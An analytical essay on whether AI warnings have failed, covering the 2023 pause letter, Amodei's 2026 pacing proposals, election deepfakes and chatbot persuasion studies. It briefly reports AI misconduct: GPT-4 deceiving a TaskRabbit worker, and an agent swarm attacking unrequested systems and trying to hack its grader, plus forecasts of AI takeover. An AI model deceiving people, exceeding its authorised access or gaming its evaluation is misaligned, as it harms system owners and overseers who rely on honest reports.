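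Precautions explain little of why GPT-2 was not widely abused. OpenAI took a specific and timely one by delaying the full release for nine months, but there is no sign that this prevented any abuse. A copy was already circulating before the full release, and no wave of abuse followed either one. The delay gave time for the credibility studies and a working detector, but it also kept researchers waiting for the model. Later precautions, such as banning accounts and refusing requests, may have reduced abuse since 2024. Their effect is hard to measure because a propagandist whom ChatGPT turns away can try another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese operator who was already using more than one.

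## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. Nobody paused, companies went on to release much stronger models, and no catastrophe followed. People who think AI warnings have a poor record therefore cite the letter as another false alarm.

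The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), has 31,810 signatures. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 at its launch, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Gary Marcus also signed. The Institute's staff wrote the text after consulting the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both signed it. The other signers saw it only when the Institute asked them to sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it.

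### What the letter contains

The letter is about a page long, and its sentences fall into five kinds.

| Kind of sentence | What the Institute wrote | Could the passing of time refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of fact | AI that competes with humans can pose profound risks; laboratories are in an "out-of-control race"; no one can understand, predict or reliably control what they are building; current systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks | No, but evidence about the industry could |
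| Question | Should we let machines flood us with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might eventually replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation? | No |
| Principle | Unelected tech leaders must not make these decisions; developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable | No |
| Request | A public and verifiable pause by all key actors; a government moratorium if they won't agree quickly; safety rules audited by outsiders; new regulators, watermarks and liability for harm | No, though a request can be unwise |
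| Forecast | AI "will cause" dramatic economic and political disruption, especially to democracy | Hardly, since it has no date |

The letter's forecast that AI will cause disruption is easy to miss. It comes at the end of a list of things governments should pay for, in a clause about institutions to cope with that disruption. The letter gives no date for the disruption or for anything else AI might do.

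The Institute did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter, but in the FAQs it suggested using the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which most researchers considered a good proxy for its power. The Institute hoped the companies would use the six months to agree on how to proceed more safely, and it expected the wider work of regulation to "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The six months were therefore the length of the requested pause, and the letter did not predict that harm would arrive by 22 September 2023.

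### The charge that it failed

Bailey (2023) argued in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* that doomsayers had usually been wrong and that people should take AI fears "with a grain of salt". The article appeared in the July issue of the libertarian magazine Reason, before the six months had ended. The failed predictions he cited were about nuclear war, famine, extinct species and oil. None was about AI or came from a signer of the letter.

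By the end of 2024, critics could point to the stronger models themselves. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research on funding was later used by Sacks, reviewed what she called the AI panic in the Techdirt article *2024*. She listed proposals by several groups, including the Future of Life Institute, to ban or strictly regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. One group's threshold for banning open-source models was so low that it would have covered Llama 2, a Meta model already in wide use. In her view, all these proposals amounted to a claim that crossing the threshold would bring doom. A reader commented that he remembered predictions throughout 2023 that AI would make humanity extinct sometime in 2024, but he did not name anyone who had made one.

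A threshold in a proposed law is not a prediction, any more than a speed limit is a prediction that every faster car will crash. Weiss-Blatt's examples are still relevant, because if a group wants to ban models above a certain size and companies then release many such models without serious harm, the group probably set its threshold too low.

Most of the signers who have explained themselves were not forecasting an imminent disaster. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers and heard from 37. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. They wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, or to get the attention of regulators and the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every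 line". The sample is small, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Still, the replies are a reason for critics not to count the signatures as thousands of failed predictions, and for the letter's supporters not to count them as thousands of expert votes for the view that AI threatens human survival.

Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, gave much the same account in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He said that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

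### What the critics get right

The letter still conveyed a lot of urgency. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The Institute quoted this and answered, "That point is now." An ordinary reader would have concluded that the danger lay in the next generation of models or the one after that.

The releases since then have been harmless, but how much that counts against the letter depends on what its supporters believed. Anyone who thought the first models beyond GPT-4 had a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe should have lowered that estimate long ago. Supporters who feared that a race would eventually produce something uncontrollable have learned much less, because the race is still going on.

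The letter's supporters cannot say that the warning prevented the disaster, because the pause it asked for never happened. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought companies had slowed down a little because of it, but admitted that it was impossible to know.

Some signers also made stronger claims elsewhere, a few of them with dates. Musk made the clearest one in 2014, in a comment on the website Edge that was soon removed. *Musk on AGI Timeframes* preserves the text, in which he expected the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within about five years, or ten at most, and added that this was not a case of crying wolf. The prediction failed, because the ten years ended in 2024 without anything like the escaped digital superintelligences he wrote about in the same comment. Although he predicted a risk rather than an event,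 a ten-year limit on a risk means little if nothing has to happen within it.

Musk made another dated forecast in October 2024, when he said that AI would be able to do anything a human can do within a year or two. Fortune (2024) reported this along with his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". The two years have passed, and AI still cannot do everything people can. Musk was also selling AI when he made the forecast, 19 months after he had signed the letter asking for a six-month pause. His company xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion.

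Other signers were more careful. In September 2023 Tegmark cited a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2026 and said it was "quite likely that we're very close to it", but he said he did not know when it would happen. That same week Harari wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that without action "within a few years we might lose control of our planet". Because he wrote "might" and "a few years", his warning is hard to call a failed prediction, though that will become easier as time passes.

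The failed-predictions argument therefore has merit against Musk, but is much weaker against Bengio, Russell or the letter itself. It would be unfair to hold all 31,810 signatories responsible for a comment that one of them made nine years earlier.

A more damaging criticism of the letter came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who also worries about losing control of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the idea of pausing "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment (whether an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend) to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If he is right, the letter was badly timed, but that does not make it a failed prediction.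 His objection also covers only part of what the Institute wanted. Governments could have used six months in 2023 to set up a regulator or write liability rules, regardless of how much researchers could learn from GPT-4.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

The pause letter is easy to confuse with the *Statement on AI Risk*, a public warning that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published ten weeks later. Its signers declared in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

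This statement is both more extreme and less demanding than the pause letter. It mentions extinction, while the letter's main text does not use that word and refers instead to losing control of civilisation. But the statement includes no pause, threshold or other policy, so a company could sign it without changing its plans. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the leaders of Meta had not signed. The release refers to "future AIs" and gives no date for the danger.

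The statement is a judgment about priorities, so nothing that has happened since 2023 could have refuted it. It therefore can't be called a failed prediction, but it is open to Andreessen's complaint, published a week after it, that believers in the danger offered no testable hypothesis. A critic of the statement has to show that the risk is too small to deserve priority. Humanity's survival for the three and a half years since then doesn't show that, just as a few years without nuclear war don't show that nuclear war was never a risk.

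### Was the letter right about the industry?

The letter's statements of fact, unlike its questions and requests, can be checked, and later events have supported most of them. Its claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks was debatable in 2023. The Institute relied partly on a Microsoft study that had found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, but the same researchers thought a complete AGI was still a long way off. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

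There is little doubt that AI companies are racing one another. Sacks himself observed in August 2025 that they kept overtaking one another with each new version, and he welcomed it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies in "an outright race to win market share" and argues that this is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, asked the American government to support international tools for slowing development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Their request suggests they doubted that companies could easily slow down on their own. "Out-of-control" is still too strong, since individual companies sometimes do hold back.

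The claim that developers could not reliably control their systems has held up best, though the evidence for it in 2023 was thin. In its FAQs, the Institute cited a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Three years later, Amodei described a much more serious case, known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei competes with OpenAI and had a reason to emphasize its problems, but he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

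The letter's claim that "no one can understand" these systems was an exaggeration. Amodei calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well, which would be impossible if researchers understood nothing about them. He fears that AI will improve faster than this understanding does.

### The idea returns in 2026

By then the Institute was demanding more. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. That statement has more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research, as Semafor reported.

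Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, two days before Trump called himself the Hoax Buster. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was now helping to build its own successors, and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm would do. His plan had three steps:

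1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

According to Karpf, Sam Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf was less impressed, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He argued that the industry should not set its own speed.

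Amodei's essay is easier to check than the 2023 letter because he gave a timeframe for one of his worries. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The warning is still conditional, but by September 2027 it should be fairly clear whether AI systems have anything like that ability. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also gave a timeframe of 6 to 12 months, for a possible AI takeover, and called for a pause.

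The "same people" version of the failed-predictions argument only partly fits Amodei. He has warned before, since he worked on the GPT-2 announcement and signed the extinction statement. But he thought the alarm behind the 2023 call for a pause was premature, and he changed his mind only after AI systems began doing what the letter's signers had feared.

### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls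 for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

This is far less than the Institute asked for in 2023. One company delayed one stage of its work for a quarter of the six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The Institute had also wanted a pause that outsiders could verify. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have turned to other work for a few weeks anyway. The public can't check this, though evaluators inside the company might be able to.

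Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the big training run waits. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development, and the group would prefer a real pause. It also leaves out the main benefit Amodei wanted, which was that six weeks of security work could make the next model harder to steal, even if it arrives almost on schedule.

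Amodei's other measure may matter more. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that 14-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept them up throughout a takeoff, and that the longer waits would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence at 37 days for the 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

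## Election deepfakes in 2024 and since

One of the questions in the pause letter was whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda. Many people expected this to happen in 2024, when the United States, India, Britain, Indonesia and dozens of other countries held elections. These forecasts are the best example critics of AI warnings have, because some gave dates that have now passed, and AI forgeries had far less effect than the most confident forecasters expected.

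### What people forecast

The most quoted forecast came from the World Economic Forum, which surveyed 1,490 experts from business, universities, government and civil society in September and early October 2023. It asked them to choose up to five risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, and 53% chose AI-generated misinformation, second to extreme weather at 66%. They also ranked misinformation, whether made with AI or not, as the most severe risk of the next two years.

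The Forum published these results in January 2024, with commentary that ranges from possibility to certainty. *The Global Risks Report 2024* (World Economic Forum, 2024) says misinformation "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" within two years and "could seriously destabilize" the legitimacy of new governments. It says social media companies "will likely be overwhelmed", but that AI-made content "will manipulate individuals, damage economies and fracture societies" over the same period. The Forum's web articles vary too. One (World Economic Forum, 2024) says people are "likely" to exploit the boom in fake content, while the main report leaves out "likely". Another, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (World Economic Forum, 2024), is firmer and predicts "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process".

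Only the sentences with "will" are dated predictions, and their deadline passed in January 2026. The 53% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can choose the five likeliest crises from a list without expecting any of them to happen. A separate survey of business leaders showed much less alarm in some of the countries about to vote. Misinformation ranked first among threats to India, but sixth for the United States, 11th for Britain and 18th for Indonesia.

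According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the 2024 American presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election". Experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and invented evidence of fraud, and intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign influence operations that were already experimenting with the technology. In an Associated Press-NORC poll in October 2023, 58% of American adults expected AI to increase the spread of false information during the election. That modest forecast probably came true, since even a small number of AI fakes would be an increase.

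At least one forecast received a formal grade. In 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, predicted that a generative AI media company would be investigated for misuse during the 2024 American election. A year later its graders had found no such investigation, but they gave the forecast a lenient "Partial" with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time", according to the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

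### The people who said it was overblown

Some researchers predicted the outcome correctly. In October 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that three fears about AI were overblown: that it would produce more misinformation, produce better misinformation, and tailor misinformation to each reader.

On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they could ever read, and most of those stories go unnoticed. The few people who read a lot of them are often strong partisans or have little trust in institutions. A larger supply would compete for the same limited attention.

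They argued that improved forgeries would matter little because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see them. AI could also help honest journalists. Because reliable news is so much more common, they wrote, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. AI reduces the cost of writing tailored messages but not of delivering them, and studies of personalised political advertising had found small effects at best.

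The three acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere. They also set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. That exclusion matters for the persuasion experiments of 2025.

### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio clip of a fabricated conversation began to circulate. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with the journalist Monika Tódová about rigging the vote. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reported in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that tens of thousands of people heard the clip. It was harder to rebut because Slovak law forbids the media to discuss election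 news just before a vote. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and The Times of London asked whether this was the first election swung by deepfakes.

The clip probably didn't decide the Slovak election. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) pointed instead to years of pro-Russian propaganda, widespread sympathy for Russia and a government that only 18% of Slovaks trusted. Much of the suspicion that the clip had changed the result rested on exit polls that had shown Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik attributed the polling error to the reluctance of Fico's distrustful supporters to talk to pollsters. Exit pollsters also question people who have just voted, so their figures already include anyone the clip had persuaded, and a gap between the exit polls and the result can't be a measure of the clip's effect.

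None of this proves that the clip had no effect. Prominent politicians shared it, and it spread on Telegram, where its reach is hard to track. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* concludes that the clip played a key role in bringing disenchanted voters to the polls, but its abstract calls the analysis "speculative and hypothetical". Analysts told the International Press Institute that they could not determine whether someone had used AI to dub an existing recording or trained a model to generate the voices from scratch.

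The use of AI is much clearer in New Hampshire. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," the voice said, according to the transcript published by the League of Women Voters. Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, had ordered the calls. He hired a New Orleans street magician, who said making the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1, PolitiFact reported.

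Wired called the robocall "only the beginning" in a headline, but PolitiFact thought it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Biden won the primary through write-in votes, since his name was not on the ballot, but nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the robocall.

The law caught up with Kramer only in part:

- The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million in September 2024. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) relies on the Truth in Caller ID Act, because he had made the calls appear to come from the phone of a prominent local Democrat. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them, had already agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the regulator first sought, as WBUR (2024) reported.
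- In June 2025 a state jury acquitted him of all 22 charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Kramer had admitted making the calls but said he meant them as a warning about AI, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).
- In November 2025 a federal court found against him by default, after he failed to appear. It ordered him to pay three voters $22,500 and permanently barred him from making similar calls. Kramer said that he would pay neither the voters nor the fine, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

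If Kramer's explanation is true, the most famous election deepfake of 2024 was itself made by someone who wanted to warn people about deepfakes.

Romania's presidential election was the most disrupted election of 2024, but AI played only a small part in it. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom pollsters had barely noticed, won the first round in November. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, two days before the run-off. Intelligence files released that week described thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts, undisclosed payments to influencers, and cyberattacks. The court cited the opaque use of AI among its reasons, but the case did not depend on a forged recording.

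An annulled election counts as a radical disruption. The Forum's sentence about elections covered all misinformation, so its supporters can fairly cite Romania as one of the "several economies" it mentioned. The annulment doesn't support the narrower prediction that deepfakes would cause the disruption.

### What the counts found

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined all 78 cases in Wired's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide and published the results in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters used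 AI for campaigning, they seemed to be trying to improve the campaign's materials rather than mislead anyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that content similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, by hiring an actor, a voice impersonator or a Photoshop expert. One of the supposed AI videos turned out to feature a real actor. People were also making far more "cheap fakes", which are misleading images or recordings produced by ordinary editing or by showing real footage out of context. The News Literacy Project, an American education non-profit, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes about the American election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

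The study has limits. Journalists compiled the database, so it includes only fakes that somebody detected, and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries. The cost estimates are Kapoor and Narayanan's own judgments and cover single items, whereas the original worry was about forgeries in bulk. The two had also predicted that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse", so they were assessing their own forecast. Other evidence supports their conclusion, however.

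Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2024 that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around that year's major elections. Fact-checkers examine only a small share of what people post, and Meta had an interest in reassuring the public. But the true share would have to be many times higher than Meta's figure to be consistent with a flood of AI misinformation.

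In reviews published during 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections they examined from January 2023 onwards. They counted 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. After the American vote, they reported no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result, partly because there was too little data on how voters had responded. They did find that AI fakes had inflamed debates and amplified other false claims. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published that July, that the predicted outsized effects had not happened and that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI.

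Precautions taken before the vote may have helped a little. Meta said its image generator had refused about 590,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the election. Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots' answers about the election. Within weeks of the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls applied to AI clones. These steps can't explain most of the calm, because a forger whom one company turned away could use another image generator or make a fake for a few hundred dollars.

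### Small effects are hard to see

A short list of known fakes does not prove that fakes had no effect. If a forged recording persuaded one voter in a hundred to switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close election. Polling errors are often larger than that, so nobody could detect the effect from the result alone. A researcher would need to compare people who heard the recording with otherwise similar people who didn't, and for most election deepfakes nobody has that data.

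Fakes also spread where researchers can't count them. De Nadal and Jančárik noted that propagandists increasingly use WhatsApp and Telegram, which hide messages from outsiders. They also noted that most of the studies showing a small audience for misinformation come from a few countries, and that a small audience can still have large political influence, as followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory did in the United States. A politician can also benefit from deepfakes without making any, by dismissing a genuine recording as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend.

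These are good reasons not to claim that AI had no influence on the elections of 2024. They do much less to defend the confident forecasts, which were of large effects, because the record counts heavily against effects of that size. If AI had been about to fracture societies within two years, dozens of national elections should have produced at least a few clear cases of it. What happened is roughly what one would expect if AI mattered only slightly: some ugly fakes, a lot of parody, and arguments about whether one audio clip in Slovakia made a difference.

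Warnings about deepfakes may have damaged the trust they were meant to protect. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* cites early research suggesting that alarm about deepfakes weakens people's faith in democracy and in election results.

### From 2025 to the midterms

Deepfakes became more convincing in 2025 but did not become decisive. Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a forged news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. This was close to the worst case, a realistic fake released too late for a full rebuttal. Connolly won by a landslide, so the result is weak evidence about what the same video could do in a close race.

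AI was used in political advertising on a much larger scale in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported 220 ads and more than $137 million in October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle.

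The dollar figures are what campaigns and their allies spent on ads containing AI material, not on AI itself. They are also too low, because the project finds the ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing, and many states require no label. Its co-director, Michael Franz, explained in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that his team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. The team may also have searched harder in 2026 than in 2024, but that could not explain an increase of more than 2,000-fold.

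The best-documented deepfakes of 2026 came from campaigns, parties and their allies, which paid to show them. The forecasters of 2023 had worried mostly about anonymous forgers and foreign governments. One ad depicted Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". PolitiFact reported that another, from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, showed an AI version of the Texas Democrat James Talarico reading aloud posts he had really written. The second ad is harder to classify because only the performance was fake.

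*Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggests why so much of this material is easy to recognise. Political consultants, influencers and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because hidden forgeries could get them sued and damage their reputations. If this is right, these risks limit deception more than the quality of the technology does, so better models would not automatically bring more of it.

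Some evidence suggests that voters might punish the practice, or at least that Democrats hoped they would. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, reported that Republicans relied heavily on AI ads while Democrats mostly avoided them. Talarico answered with an ad labelled "Made by humans, not AI". Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, noted that it was still unknown whether any of this had moved votes. A month after the election, it is too early for careful studies of voters.

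Safeguards at AI companies remained inconsistent. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a legal institute that works on voting rights, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even fakes they had made themselves, and some still produced false election images on request, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

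The midterms make the old warnings look more accurate than they did at the end of 2024. People who said that AI-made political content would become common were right, though about two years early. The Forum's predictions still failed. Its two-year period had ended ten months before the vote, and it had forecast fractured societies, while the midterms brought many tasteless advertisements.

### Chatbots that change minds

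A deepfake shows people something false, while a chatbot can argue with them, answer their objections and supply evidence for as long as they keep talking. Two large studies published in December 2025 tested how persuasive this is, and their results are the strongest reason not to dismiss AI's influence on elections altogether.

In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had voters discuss an election with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to support one of the candidates. They ran the experiment before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults.

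| Experiment | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points on a 100-point scale among likely Trump voters; 1.5 among likely Harris voters |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points among voters who favoured the other side |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points among voters who favoured the other side |
| Britain, political issues | 76,977 | About 16 points with the most persuasive setup; 26 among people who had disagreed at first |

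Even the smaller American effect for Harris was about four times that of typical campaign ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual-sounding information it put in its answers. Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added very little. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

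Simon, Altay and Mercier were therefore right that personalisation would matter little. They were less right that AI would struggle to persuade people because persuasion is difficult. They had left out chatbots that converse with voters as too speculative, but something close to that is what worked. People who were confident sceptics in 2023 should have revised the part of their argument about persuasion.

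The experiments do not show that chatbots could swing an election. Researchers recruited participants and paid them to hold a political conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to get undecided voters to start one and stay in it. The change in opinion measured right after a conversation also fades. In the British study, somewhat more than a third of it remained after a month. Both sides in a real campaign can use chatbots, so their efforts may partly cancel out.

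Lin and colleagues had to pay people to talk to their chatbots, but voters are starting to consult AI about elections on their own. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race on the ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary, Xinhua reported. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Groups on the left and the right now advise candidates on how to influence what chatbots tell voters about them. Unlike the chatbots in the experiments, most of the ones voters use are not set up to persuade anyone.

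### Are these the people who warn of extinction?

The most confident election forecasts did fail, as the failed-predictions argument claims. Some of them, made by a prominent organisation with the support of many experts, predicted large harms by specific dates. The harms did not occur by then, and precautions were only a small part of the reason. Some researchers had explained in advance why the predictions would fail. A government that had passed strict laws in January 2024 because it expected AI to fracture society by 2026 would have acted on a bad forecast.

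But most of these forecasters were not warning about AI catastrophe. The Forum's 1,490 experts ranked misinformation as the most severe risk over the next two years, and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th over the same period and sixth over ten years. They were business leaders, academics and officials worried about politics and the media, and AI was one of their concerns. Their mistake counts much more against the Forum's next list of risks than against a computer scientist's argument about losing control of superintelligence.

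The two groups do overlap. Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times in May 2023 that he feared people would "not be able to know what is true anymore", which Simon, Altay and Mercier quoted as an example of the alarm. He signed the one-sentence statement on extinction later that month. So did Sam Altman, who had just told a Senate committee that AI's ability to manipulate voters was among his greatest concerns. Gary Marcus, who signed the pause letter, had also warned of a surge in AI misinformation. Altman expressed a worry, not a prediction, but a critic may fairly count Hinton's remark against him, even though Hinton gave no date.

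Michael Osborne, an Oxford researcher who has warned of existential risk from AI, publicly changed his mind about the danger of deepfakes. In late 2023 he criticised "AI minimizers" for denying it. By April 2024, seven months before the American election, he was writing that AI would be to misinformation what a snowball is to the ocean, The Daily Beast reported. He could change his mind about deepfakes without changing it about extinction, because the danger of deepfakes depends on how voters choose what to believe, while the risk of extinction depends on whether people can control machines more capable than themselves.

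## Forecasts of runaway and imminent AI

People who fear losing control of AI more capable than humans usually have some account of how it would arrive. Sacks attacked one such account in an August 2025 post. He said that people warning of catastrophe had assumed a fast takeoff and expected one model to leave the rest behind. Readers can check both claims against what those people published before 2025. He also said that the leading models were close in capability and were specialising. Those claims describe the industry at the time, and it may have changed since.

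### The runaway leader

People did hold the view that Sacks attacked. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI with general intelligence could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people add inventions over decades. Yudkowsky thought that researchers who had built something like a human mind would reach superintelligence within a few hours to a few years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

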